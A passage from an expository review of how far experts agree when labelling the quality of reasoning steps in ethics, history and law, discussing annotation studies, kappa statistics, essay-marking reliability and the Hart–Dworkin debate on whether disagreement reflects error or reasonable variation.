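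Huang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the assistants missed the switches or the form was too coarse to record them. The assistants may also have noticed the switches and seen nothing wrong with them. Many ethicists would call an answer thorough if it considered the daughter's promise, then her son's health, then what a loving parent would do, even though it draws on three theories. The models had also been told to consider several perspectives. In a separate experiment, telling models to use a single theory lowered their accuracy on benchmark questions from 60.8% to 53.4%. So the assistants may not have shared the standard of coherence used in the form.

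Another task was to identify the theory behind each step by dividing 100 points among five theories. The paper reports how closely the assistants matched a model that did the same task, but not how closely they matched one another. The average similarity between human and model was 0.859, where 1 means that both divided the points in the same proportions. However, the measure used, cosine similarity, can give high scores to poor matches when none of the numbers are negative. The paper's own example of a division is 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. Somebody who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would score 0.82 against it. Swapping the top two theories would score 0.97, even though it changes the main theory.

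The remaining task was the closest to judging an inference. The assistants judged whether an answer was justified in moving from one theory to another between steps. They said yes in 85 of 90 judgments (94.4%). Five rejections are too few to show whether the assistants would agree about unjustified moves, and the same limitation applies to the law students, who found nearly every legal step present.

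The assistants' judgments also differ sharply from those of the model that assessed such moves across the whole dataset. The model gave the answers an average score of about 0.19 out of 1 for justified moves. Answers with no switch automatically received 1 and made up 16% to 18% of the total, so they account for nearly all of that average. The model must have rejected almost every move it examined, or accepted it with very little confidence. The paper treats the assistants' judgments as support for its automatic labels, but the two disagree on whether the moves were justified.

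### Professional ethicists

None of these studies had professional ethicists independently judge the same moral arguments step by step. Agreement among other people on easier questions doesn't show whether ethicists would agree. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), Becker, Sommer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 between two annotators with a background in linguistics, but the annotators were deciding whether a passage of German text used moral values to press a demand, not whether the argument was good. Chiu and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison of philosophers and AI systems by Kilov and colleagues as some of the closest earlier work. To help answer the question, such a comparison would also need to report how far the philosophers agreed with each other.

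Two experts checked answers against the *MoReBench* rubrics and agreed with a kappa of 0.75. About a quarter of the rubric criteria concern the logic of the reasoning, but the kappa pools these with simpler criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a particular person's interests. The experts' existing judgements may show whether they agree less when judging how an argument fits together, even when given a colleague's standard, if a separate kappa is calculated for the logic criteria.

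## How far do historians agree when they judge historical reasoning?

A historical argument can call for several kinds of judgment, and historians may agree on some but not others. In 1923 the Chinese historian Gu Jiegang argued that people in each age had extended the history they inherited. *Beyond Similarity* (Wang, Si and Wang, 2026) summarises his evidence, part of which came from comparing old texts. The *Odes*, an early collection of poems, mention the legendary ruler Yu but not Yao or Shun, while the later *Analects* of Confucius praise both. Gu also thought that the chapter linking these rulers in a succession was a late imitation of archaic style.

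Anyone who reads classical Chinese can check which rulers each text mentions. Deciding whether the chapter's style fits its supposed date requires knowing how people wrote at the time. Deciding whether the evidence supports Gu's conclusion is harder still, because the poets may have known about Yao and Shun but had no reason to mention them. A label on an interpretive step would record this last kind of judgment, the kind researchers have measured least.

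### Did one text borrow from another?

Wang and colleagues studied a task that starts with checking sources and ends with interpretation. They had twelve language models look for places where the *Book of Han*, a first-century CE history, reuses the *Analects*. The models proposed 3,489 different pairs of passages. Two people, whom the paper calls domain experts, independently decided whether each pair was a real case of borrowing, and a third settled their disagreements. These three people judged extracted passages rather than steps in a historian's argument.

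In some pairs the history copies a line almost word for word. In others it only alludes to one, as when an edict mentions Confucius's advice to a duke without repeating a single character of it. The task definition excluded shared topics and common vocabulary, so the experts had to decide how much resemblance was enough. (Two earlier scholars who counted the quotations by hand arrived at 237 and 447, though both expected to have missed some.)

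One expert accepted 1,930 pairs (55.3%) and the other about 3,469 (99.4%). They agreed on only 56% of the pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.01. Wang and colleagues don't report kappa, because they consider it uninformative for labels this lopsided. The looser expert accepted every pair the stricter one did, plus another 1,539.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the experts used the same criterion but applied it with different strictness, which would produce this pattern. If the experts had been looking for different things, each would normally have accepted some pairs that the other rejected, as the readers of French judgments did.

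The evidence for that is weaker than 1,539 pairs might suggest, because only the 20 pairs that the looser expert rejected could have broken the pattern. The stricter expert rejected all 20 too, which would happen by chance about once in ten million times, so the two clearly agreed about the worst candidates. Nobody knows whether they would have ranked the other 3,469 alike. To find out, researchers could ask the looser expert to pick the 1,539 least convincing of those and check whether the stricter expert had rejected the same ones.

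The third expert, who could see both sets of labels, rejected 59.9% of the disputed pairs and accepted the other 617, so the gold labels fall between the first two experts' labels in strictness. Wang and colleagues then rescored the same model proposals using only the stricter expert's labels. Every model's precision, the share of its proposals counted as correct, fell by 9 to 23 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.94).

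The models would have scored higher on the looser expert's labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest precision, with 55.9% of its 578 proposals correct according to the gold labels. The looser expert rejected at most 20 of them, so the model's precision on that expert's labels would be at least 96.5%. These results are a reasonable guide to which model is better at the task, but each model's score depends largely on which expert's labels are used.

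The experts also labelled five features of each pair. The table gives their agreement on the 1,930 pairs that both had accepted, before the third expert saw them.

| Feature | Options | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Quotation or paraphrase | 87.3% | 0.71 |
| Aspect | Borrowed content or structure | 98.9% | 0.70 |
| Source-marking | Explicit, marked or unmarked | 85.9% | 0.77 |
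| Function | Background, support, application or critique | 58.9% | 0.32 |
| Stance | Positive, neutral, negative or complex | 77.0% | 0.27 |

Agreement is high when the experts can look for matching words or a named source, and low when they have to work out why the writer borrowed the passage. In one disputed pair, a courtier defends the crown prince by calling him "diligent and fond of learning", a phrase from the *Analects*. Both experts called it an unmarked quotation with a positive stance, but one thought the courtier was citing the *Analects* to support his claim, and the other thought he was applying its standard of talent to a living person. The third expert chose the second reading.

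Wang and colleagues say such disagreement is inherent in the task rather than a failure of annotation. Some of it may come from the labelling form, though, which allowed only one function per pair, even though the courtier could have been doing both. The same choice between support and application accounts for at least 345 of the roughly 790 disagreements about function.

### Could someone have written this in 1914?

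Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked experts to judge whether texts fitted a period. They chose 250 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, a disease that writers then often blamed on a fungus. Another described a sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had three models answer it: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on the period passages.

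Three expert coders each judged 120 whole short answers, deciding whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have written them. The paper refers to readers with doctorates who have studied the period, but it doesn't call the coders historians. After a round of calibration and discussion, the coders agreed 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.554.

The difficulty of the task seems to explain the modest kappa better than the lopsided verdicts to which Underwood and colleagues attribute it. The coders often had to research what people knew in 1914. They also had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to sound plausible for that year, which they couldn't look up. "Plausible" verdicts were twice as common as "not plausible" ones, but this explains very little of the modest kappa, because the same raw agreement on evenly split verdicts would give a kappa of only about 0.59.

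The paper calls this direct approach a failure, and low agreement wasn't the only problem. The coders found 80% of the specially trained model's answers plausible, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for GPT-4o-mini, but they hadn't judged any genuine passages in the same way. If they would also have found only 80% of those plausible, the specially trained model's answers would have matched genuine passages on this measure.

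So the researchers switched to an "intruder test". New experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from the models and one from a period book, and had to pick out the one from the book. They chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They chose the specially trained model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

This question has a known answer, so the researchers could measure how often the experts were right, not just how often they agreed. But an expert can pick out the genuine passage without deciding whether the other three contain an anachronism. Some model answers were identifiable from remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to 20% of a model's output. The test also needs a genuine passage for comparison, so it can't by itself label a new piece of reasoning.

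### Comparing an answer with several others

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a benchmark of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context. For example, one asks how the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have judged, in 1922, how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu held that Indians themselves had taken the lead. One of the wrong answers is a genuine passage from an 1882 colonial report that credits Macaulay. The benchmark only tests which account fits Basu's view, not which one the evidence supports, which historians could dispute.

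For 520 of the simpler questions, a model judge compares the answer with a genuine one and passes it if it is at least as good. The researchers concluded that pass or fail was too crude for the other 346, even with expert human judges. They use several reference answers for each of these instead: one or more genuine passages and three to seven others, some written by models and some taken from the wrong period or author. Claude Sonnet 5 compares every pair of reference answers in both orders, following a list of reasons for rejecting an answer. A Bradley–Terry model, similar to the rating system in chess, then gives each one a strength $\theta$, so that the chance of answer $a$ beating answer $b$ is

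$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \theta_b)}}$$

A new answer goes through the same comparisons with all the reference answers. Its score depends on how its strength compares with the average for the genuine passages, on a scale where a typical genuine passage scores 0.90.

One question is about American coastal artillery in 1861. Its two genuine passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and an imitation by Claude Opus 5 has a strength of 1.34. By the formula, the stronger genuine passage has a 95% chance of beating the weaker one, and the weaker one has a 51% chance of beating the imitation. The gaps between strengths are rough because some answers win or lose all their comparisons. With a single reference answer, a model's score could depend heavily on which genuine passage the researchers had picked. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65 and scored 0.16, probably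 because it seemed too confident that rifled guns would prevail.

To test the rankings, six human judges chose the better of two model answers for 90 questions, with two judges for each pair. They agreed with each other on 66.7% of the pairs (a kappa of about 0.33 if chance agreement is 50%) and with the model's ranking about as often (68.9%). The researchers deliberately included many close pairs, so the 66.7% can't be compared directly with the earlier coders' 79.4%. It still shows that people often disagree when they compare answers side by side.

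### Does an account play down what happened?

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested whether language models repeat distorted accounts of the past. For each of 500 events, they paired a mainstream account with a documented distortion, such as the Soviet claim that a nuclear disaster was a minor industrial accident. Models then wrote about the events in forms ranging from textbook chapters to museum labels. Five people judged 30 of the responses against both accounts, and their agreement was moderate (AC1 = 0.56).

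The main text calls these raters "human experts", but an appendix identifies them as volunteer graduate students in natural language processing. The paper also says that no professional historians helped build the dataset or evaluate the responses. The figure therefore doesn't show how far historians agree.

The raters also judged whole responses, and had to fail any that played down the event. Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" would clearly fail. But an 80-word museum label has to leave out most of what happened, so careful readers might disagree about whether an omission plays down the event or just saves space.

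AC1 may also overstate the students' agreement. The study's three model judges agreed 77.7% of the time and had an AC1 of 0.656, but because one label made up about 78% of the total, their kappa would be only about 0.36. If the students' labels were equally lopsided, their AC1 of 0.56 would mean a kappa of about 0.17.

Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model judges are at least as consistent as people, because the models' majority vote matched the students' majority vote with an AC1 of 0.724. But a majority vote usually varies less than one person's label, so comparing this figure with agreement between individual students is unfair.

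### Marking history essays

None of these studies asked historians to rate separate causal or interpretive steps, such as Gu's inference from what the *Odes* leave out. Studies of essay marking don't either, because markers grade whole essays, but they do show how practising historians judge a complete argument.

In *Gender, 'bias', assessment and feedback* (2005), 50 historians at universities in England and Wales marked two undergraduate essays. They varied considerably in the grades they gave and in what they praised or criticised. Their comments are the closest evidence here to judgments of particular parts of an argument, although each marker chose what to comment on. A Times Higher Education news report on the same project, *Marking under fire as essay grades are exposed as 'a lottery'*, quotes a researcher as saying that only 50% of academics could agree on the grade. If this means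 that half gave the most common grade, two markers picked at random would agree at most half the time.

Some of this variation may have little to do with historical reasoning. In a letter about the project, Robson, Francis and Read wrote that markers strongly emphasized style when asked what they generally looked for. Two historians could think equally well of an argument but grade it differently because one cared more about the prose.

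Times Higher Education also reported on a study of 24 academics in history, chemistry, nursing and psychology, all with experience as external examiners. Each marked five pieces of work that universities had placed on the border between an upper and a lower second, the two middle classes of a British degree. Their marks ranged from a first to a third, and only seven markers put all five pieces within two adjacent grade bands. These figures combine four subjects, so they don't show whether the historians agreed less than the chemists.

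School exams allow a better comparison between subjects. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, explains that senior examiners set the "definitive" mark for certain answers in advance, and other examiners then mark those answers without knowing which they are. On a single exam paper, the chance of getting the definitive grade was just over 62% in history and more than 85% in physics, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. These figures measure agreement with a senior examiner, and two ordinary examiners may well agree with each other less often. If each gave the definitive grade 62% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 38% to 53% of papers.

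Most of the differences in grades are small. Tes, an education magazine, reports that for every qualification Ofqual examined, the chance of getting a result within one grade of the definitive grade was above 95%.

History examiners can agree more often than physics examiners. In an earlier experiment reported by Tes, the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment removed the marks from 400 history and physics papers and had examiners grade them without consulting anyone. Their grades matched the originals for 40% of the history papers and about a quarter of the physics papers. This suggests that physics examiners' overall impressions of a paper are no more reliable than history examiners'. It also suggests that physics examiners usually agree so well partly because they add up many small marks under a detailed scheme.

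## Is low agreement a fault of the labelling or a feature of the domain?

Physics examiners agree more often when a detailed scheme tells them how to award each mark. Better instructions might do the same for step-quality labels in law or ethics, but that depends on why the labellers disagree. There are three main explanations:

- **The error view:** each step has one true label, and labellers who disagree have slipped, lacked information or misunderstood the instructions. Better instructions or more labellers should remove most of the disagreement.
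- **The variation view:** some steps have several defensible labels, so careful experts can go on disagreeing although none of them has made a mistake.
- **The hidden-answer view:** each step has a right label, but experts can't always find it or prove it to one another.

Disagreements over different steps may need different explanations. If a labeller marks step 1 of the scooter argument as failing because she misread the bylaw, the error view is plainly right about her label. It is much less clear which view is right about step 2, which classifies the scooter as a vehicle.

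### How much can better labelling fix?

Machine learning researchers have usually taken the error view. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which is about unstated premises in arguments, describes the traditional approach as treating disagreement as noise and merging the labels to get rid of it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out the assumptions behind this approach as a measurement model. For a label on a numerical scale, and leaving out repeated sessions, it is

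$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the label that person $i$ gives to step $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other terms are sources of error: $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the step, $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of the labeller, such as strictness or a lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is a passing lapse, for example from tiredness.

Lapses tend to cancel out as more labellers are added, and so do personal tendencies if some people are strict and others lenient. But the majority will still be wrong about a step that misleads nearly everyone. Suppose five experts label a step independently. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the step is deceptive and each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than one expert alone.

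Better instructions and fuller information remove some disagreement. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, for example, agreed more about risk of bias as they gained practice with detailed instructions. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues had two law students and a lawyer mark passages that supported or opposed the outcome of Swiss court cases. They gave everyone the complete case so that prior knowledge of it wouldn't lead to different readings. The experts' markings overlapped a lot on the German cases, even before they discussed their differences, but less on the passages opposing the outcome, which they found harder to identify.

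We can't tell from a low agreement figure alone whether the fault lies in the labelling or the domain is subjective. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that researchers usually reason in a circle, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. The mathematicians in ProcessBench were often divided over where the first error in an olympiad solution was, so by that reasoning finding the error would be a subjective task.

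### When are several labels defensible?

The term *human label variation*, which Barbara Plank introduced in 2022, favours the variation view. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains that she preferred it to "disagreement", which could suggest that at least one person is wrong.

Real data often contain both reasonable disagreement and error. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give an example in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said that it follows, 17 said that it neither follows nor conflicts, and one said that it conflicts. The 17 have a reasonable case, because something generally true of technology may not be true of electronics, but the single judgement of conflict looks like a mistake.

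Some legal datasets allow for several correct labels. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 239 citations of earlier court decisions. Its annotations list every description a reasonable legal expert would accept of how the later court treated the earlier case. Forty-six citations (19%) had more than one acceptable description. Some of these descriptions barely differ, so experts don't necessarily disagree about all 46 citations. Two lawyers may have the same opinion of what happened even if one says the court "criticized" a decision and the other says it "questioned" it. Demir and Canbaz left out ambiguous citations, on which reasonable experts might disagree, and those may be the best examples of real variation.

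*Perspectivism* applies the variation view by keeping each labeller's judgments. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) contrasts tasks where annotators differ in competence with tasks where their identities shape lasting disagreements. It acknowledges that the boundary between tasks with and without a single truth is poorly defined.

*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) argues that all gold labels depend on people's choices, and that different choices would have produced different labels. That is true of mathematics datasets too, where somebody has to decide whether a missing justification counts as an error. But no such choice would make a false equation true, so some gold labels may still be better than others, even though people construct them all.

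### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) contains the best-known philosophical argument for something like the variation view in law. He argued that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. A judge can't deduce whether a rule that uses the word applies to a case in the penumbra. The judge has to decide, and the argument for the decision can be sound without being logically conclusive.

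In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. He discussed an electric toy car, a case close to the scooter. The people who banned vehicles decided that quiet in the park is worth the loss of cars, but they never considered whether it is also worth the loss of children's toys. Whoever applies the rule has to ask whether the toy is enough like a car in the ways that matter, and in effect makes a choice.

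The legal research project COHUBICOL applies this to a scooter and notes that the court's reasoning would have the same structure however it classified the scooter.

Hart's argument also applies to labelling instructions. He wrote that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they contain general words that need interpreting too. Mao's labellers had this problem with the instruction "substantially answers". A researcher could make lawyers agree about the scooter by defining a vehicle as anything with a motor that carries a person, but the lawyers would then also have to agree that the bylaw keeps out electric wheelchairs. Hart warned against this kind of certainty because it settles cases before anyone has thought about them.

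The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even the core cases were settled. As Schauer recounts in a law review article, Fuller asked whether the rule against vehicles would stop a group of patriots from mounting a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but on a pedestal it doesn't endanger or disturb anyone. If Fuller's example works, researchers can't avoid contested steps just by choosing familiar objects, because lawyers may still disagree about whether a rule's purpose can override its ordinary meaning.

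Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that judges simply have to choose when the rules don't settle a case. In "Hard Cases" (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a judge should look for the interpretation that best fits past legal decisions and gives them the best moral justification. He often used the example of *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court denied him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin concluded that the law includes principles as well as rules, and that principles can settle a case the rules leave open.

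Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited learning and patience, who could work out the best interpretation of a whole legal system. Real judges can't do that, so they disagree, but Dworkin thought that nearly every hard case still has a right answer. He noted that lawyers on both sides of a hard case claim to be right about what the law is. This is only moderate evidence that a right answer exists, since people can misunderstand their own practice. He had a stronger reply to those who demand proof, which was that lawyers' inability to prove an answer doesn't show that there isn't one.

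Hercules would classify the scooter by studying the other bylaws, earlier rulings and the best reasons for having the rule. If two lawyers disagree about step 2, Dworkin would normally say that one of them is wrong. But that lawyer's label is a labelling error only if she would withdraw it, and she might reread everything and still stand by it.

A researcher would see the same split in the labels whether Hart or Dworkin was right. The majority's label is evidence of the right answer if step 2 has one and experts are better than chance at finding it. But if lawyers have to choose between open alternatives, the label shows only which choice is more popular.

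### Shared criteria, different weights

Open texture is about uncertainty in applying general words. Experts can also disagree because they weigh the same considerations differently.

W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) that people will always dispute the proper use of concepts such as art and democracy. These concepts express approval and combine several elements, which people can reasonably rank differently. Gallie imagined a sport in which each team has its own style and supporters argue about which team plays best, with no score to settle the matter. A sound legal argument seems to be a similar concept. Most lawyers value fidelity to the text, to precedent and to purpose, but they don't all rank them the same way. They could therefore disagree about what "sound" means in the labelling instructions even if they agreed about everything else.

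Gallie didn't think every long-running dispute was like this. He required the rivals to be interpreting a shared example or tradition, which separates a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for different things. If some labellers use "unsound" to mean false and others use it to mean irrelevant or unhelpful, they may only be confused, and clearer instructions would help.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls called the ordinary reasons reasonable people reach different moral and political conclusions the *burdens of judgment*. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree on the relevant considerations may weigh them differently, partly because they have lived different lives. In the house example, two ethicists could agree that the promise and the son's health both matter but disagree about which matters more.

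Rawls distinguished these burdens from prejudice, self-interest and wilful blindness, so sincerity alone doesn't make a judgment reasonable. He also didn't conclude that moral questions have no true answers. His account explains why disagreement lasts but is compatible with both the variation view and the hidden-answer view.

Thomas Kuhn made a similar argument about science in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", a 1973 lecture. Scientists agree that a good theory should be accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful, but they can apply or weigh these criteria differently. Copernicus's astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's and conflicted with the physics of its time, but it gave a simpler account of the general pattern of planetary motion. Astronomers with the same criteria could therefore reasonably choose different theories. Kuhn thought this disagreement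 benefited science, because a new theory needs supporters willing to develop it before the evidence is decisive.

Astronomers no longer disagree about whether the Earth moves, because later evidence settled the question. The hidden-answer view is easier to test in a case like this than in law or ethics, because no observation will show, for example, whether a scooter is really a vehicle.

### What do split votes show?

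Disagreement among judges at the European Court of Human Rights is hard to attribute to error, because they vote after studying the same file and deliberating together. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes on 17,604 alleged violations in about 11,000 cases. The judges split on about 7% of these allegations. In chambers of seven judges, about 60% of the split votes had only one dissenter.

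Slips probably explain few of these dissents. The researchers knew of no evidence of carelessness at this court and assumed it was rare, but they didn't measure it. Missing information is also an unlikely explanation, because the judges had much more to work with than the specialists in the earlier study of rationales for case outcomes.

The 7% can't be compared with the rate of disagreement between independent labellers because it covers only the disagreements that survived deliberation. People outside the court don't know how many judges changed their minds. Committees of three judges decide cases under well-established law, and the Convention requires their decisions to be unanimous, so any committee cases in the data lower the rate. Judges may also decide that a minor disagreement isn't worth a dissent.

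A dissent shows that a qualified judge with full information was not persuaded. It doesn't show that both sides are right, since one side may have misunderstood the law, and that side could be the majority. The majority decides the case, but at the European Court of Human Rights, the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, sometimes disagrees with a chamber's earlier ruling.

Lone dissents are especially hard to interpret. Each chamber includes a judge from the accused country, and studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that these judges dissent more often than the other judges when the court finds a violation. They may be biased towards their own country, but they may also know its law better.

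Judges also vote on outcomes, not on steps of reasoning. Judges who vote together can have different reasons, and a dissenter may accept every step except the final judgment that a restriction was unnecessary. The rate of disagreement about individual steps could therefore be higher or lower than 7%.

The researchers also looked for features of cases that went with closer votes, measuring division by entropy, which is 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.68 for a 4–3 vote. (The reported averages must exclude unanimous votes, because including them would bring the averages close to zero.) Average entropy was 0.51 when the accused country had a strong democratic reputation and 0.48 otherwise, a small difference equivalent to about one in six of the split votes changing from 6–1 to 5–2. The average was 0.62 for vulnerable applicants and 0.50 for others, but this is weaker evidence than the paper suggests,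 because the reported t-value implies a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 in the paper.

Judges were slightly less divided on cases that the court listed as "key cases", which often raise new legal issues, than on others (0.48 against 0.50). Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement has more to do with the social and political context of a case than with uncertainty in the law. The key cases are weak evidence for this, because the court chooses them after they are decided and, as the researchers suggest, may prefer cases on which the judges agreed.

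Split votes were also harder for a model trained to predict the court's decisions. It scored 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones. But among the split votes, the model's difficulty had almost no relation to how divided the judges were. The lower score doesn't support one of the three views over the others, because noisy labels, open choices or answers that are hard to find could each cause it.

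### Is variation worth preserving for its own sake?

Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that researchers should treat human label variation as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. Researchers first regarded it as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Language models now advise many people and can influence their political beliefs, so a dataset that merges everyone's labels can impose a false consensus on a large scale. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that developers should preserve variation because it expresses the diversity of human values, even if this adds to their costs. They also say developers should choose annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose a sample, and release each person's labels.

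The argument is about preference data, which record which of two model answers people like better, and it is harder to apply to step-quality labels. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators prefer different answers to a request for blue cocktail recipes, and each is the authority on their own preference. But a lawyer who passes step 2 makes a claim about the law, and she could be wrong.

Xu, Santosh and Plank accept that courts also have to reach a decision. They suggest that an AI system could give one answer but preserve the different views in its reasoning, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions. The proposal is sensible, but the benefits they cite, accountability and help with future legal reasoning, show only that dissents are useful, which is a weaker conclusion than theirs.

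A more practical objection is that preserving every label also preserves the errors. The paper cites a study of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement. Fewer than a quarter of those cases were due to pure error, but that could still be a lot of mistakes, and Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge that researchers can't yet reliably separate them from real variation. A model trained on all the labels could learn to treat a misreading of a statute as a legitimate minority opinion.

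Experts can also share a bias. If every lawyer in a study trained in the same tradition, they might all accept a step that lawyers elsewhere would reject, and the data would contain no disagreement to preserve. A more diverse pool would help, but someone has to decide which lawyers to include, and even then its members can share a mistake common throughout the profession.

A more modest reason to keep individual labels is that nobody can recover them from a merged label, and researchers often don't know yet which disagreements are errors. This is a good reason on all three views.

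### What does each view predict?

The three views predict different behaviour from experts when they relabel the same steps, discuss them, or label many related steps. In the table, "school" means a group with a shared approach, such as lawyers who put a rule's wording first or lawyers who put its purpose first.

| | Error view | Variation view | Hidden-answer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relabelling after a break** | Experts withdraw many of their disputed labels | Experts mostly keep their labels and reasons | Experts mostly keep their labels, but may waver on the hardest steps |
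| **Discussion with the same information** | Most disputes end, and separate groups reach the same label | Some disputes remain, and experts may accept one another's labels as reasonable | Some disputes remain, but better arguments move experts towards the same label |
| **Clustering by school** | Little, after allowing for strictness and expertise | Members of a school take the same side on related steps | Possible, if members of a school share a mistake |

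Chew and colleagues express the variation view by giving each labeller an individual truth:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the lasting difference between labeller $i$'s interpretation of step $j$ and the shared one. Under the error view it is zero. To find out which model fits better, Chew and colleagues propose asking labellers whether they accept one another's labels. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, the labellers are probably trying to measure the same thing and finding some items hard. If it depends more on who gave the label and who is judging it, with some pairs regularly accepting each other's labels, the labellers probably have different interpretations. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to show a mixture.

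This method can't separate the variation view from the hidden-answer view, because a lasting difference could be a defensible interpretation or a lasting mistake. Relabelling can be misleading too. In an example from Chew and colleagues, a labeller decides whether the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. The remark could be sincere or sarcastic, so she might change her answer without having made a slip either time. A lawyer who is torn over the scooter might do the same.

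Presenting the lawyers with new arguments is a better way to separate these two views. If lawyers from both schools read the park's earlier rulings and a history of the bylaw, and nearly all of them then moved towards the same label for step 2, that would suggest there was a right answer that some of them had missed. If each school instead found support for its original label in the new material, the variation view would look more plausible, although Dworkin could still reply that none of the lawyers had the abilities of Hercules, his ideal judge.

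## How can labelling error be told apart from reasoned disagreement?

A *labelling error* is a label that the labeller would withdraw after rereading the item and the instructions. *Reasoned disagreement* is a difference that remains after labellers have corrected their errors and worked from the same information and instructions. Both definitions depend on what labellers would do under better conditions, so researchers have to create those conditions and ask the labellers again.

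### Asking the same expert again

The simplest check is to give experts some of the same items again weeks or months later, without showing them their earlier labels. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this as the standard way to measure a labeller's consistency. It also warns that the method is expensive, and that labellers may be careless or relax their standards when tired.

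Consistency depends heavily on how hard the case is. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who reread breast biopsies six months after first diagnosing them. They agreed with their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, but for only 53% of cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites another study in which agreement among pathologists on atypia was 48%. The comparison is rough, but pathologists seem to agree with themselves about atypia only slightly more often than with one another.

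Interpretive labels can be just as unstable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story with one of seven words, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, the reader often gave the same sequence of roles but started a role slightly earlier or later.

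These changes are hard to call errors, because the reader had devised the labels and there were no written definitions to misapply. But they don't seem to reflect a settled point of view either. If a second reader had labelled the myths differently, the difference might have been no larger than the variation in the first reader's own labels.

If two lawyers each have an 80% chance of passing a reasoning step and a 20% chance of failing it, chance alone will lead them to give it different labels 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Each will contradict her own earlier label equally often. Researchers therefore need to compare how often experts disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves before concluding that they hold different views.

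*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) compares how consistently people rated ambiguous pictures with how closely they agreed with each other. Six of the raters rated some of the pictures again after five months. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.788, significantly higher than the correlation between different people. So the raters did differ from one another, but some of the spread came from individual raters' inconsistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. Their repeat ratings never moved by more than one point, while correlations between raters were only 0.45 to 0.69. This also suggests lasting differences between people, though staying within one point is an easier test than a high correlation.

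An annotator who gives the same label twice can still be wrong. In an invented example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. A lawyer who has misunderstood a statute may likewise repeat a wrong label. She may also repeat it just because she remembers her first one.

### Asking for reasons

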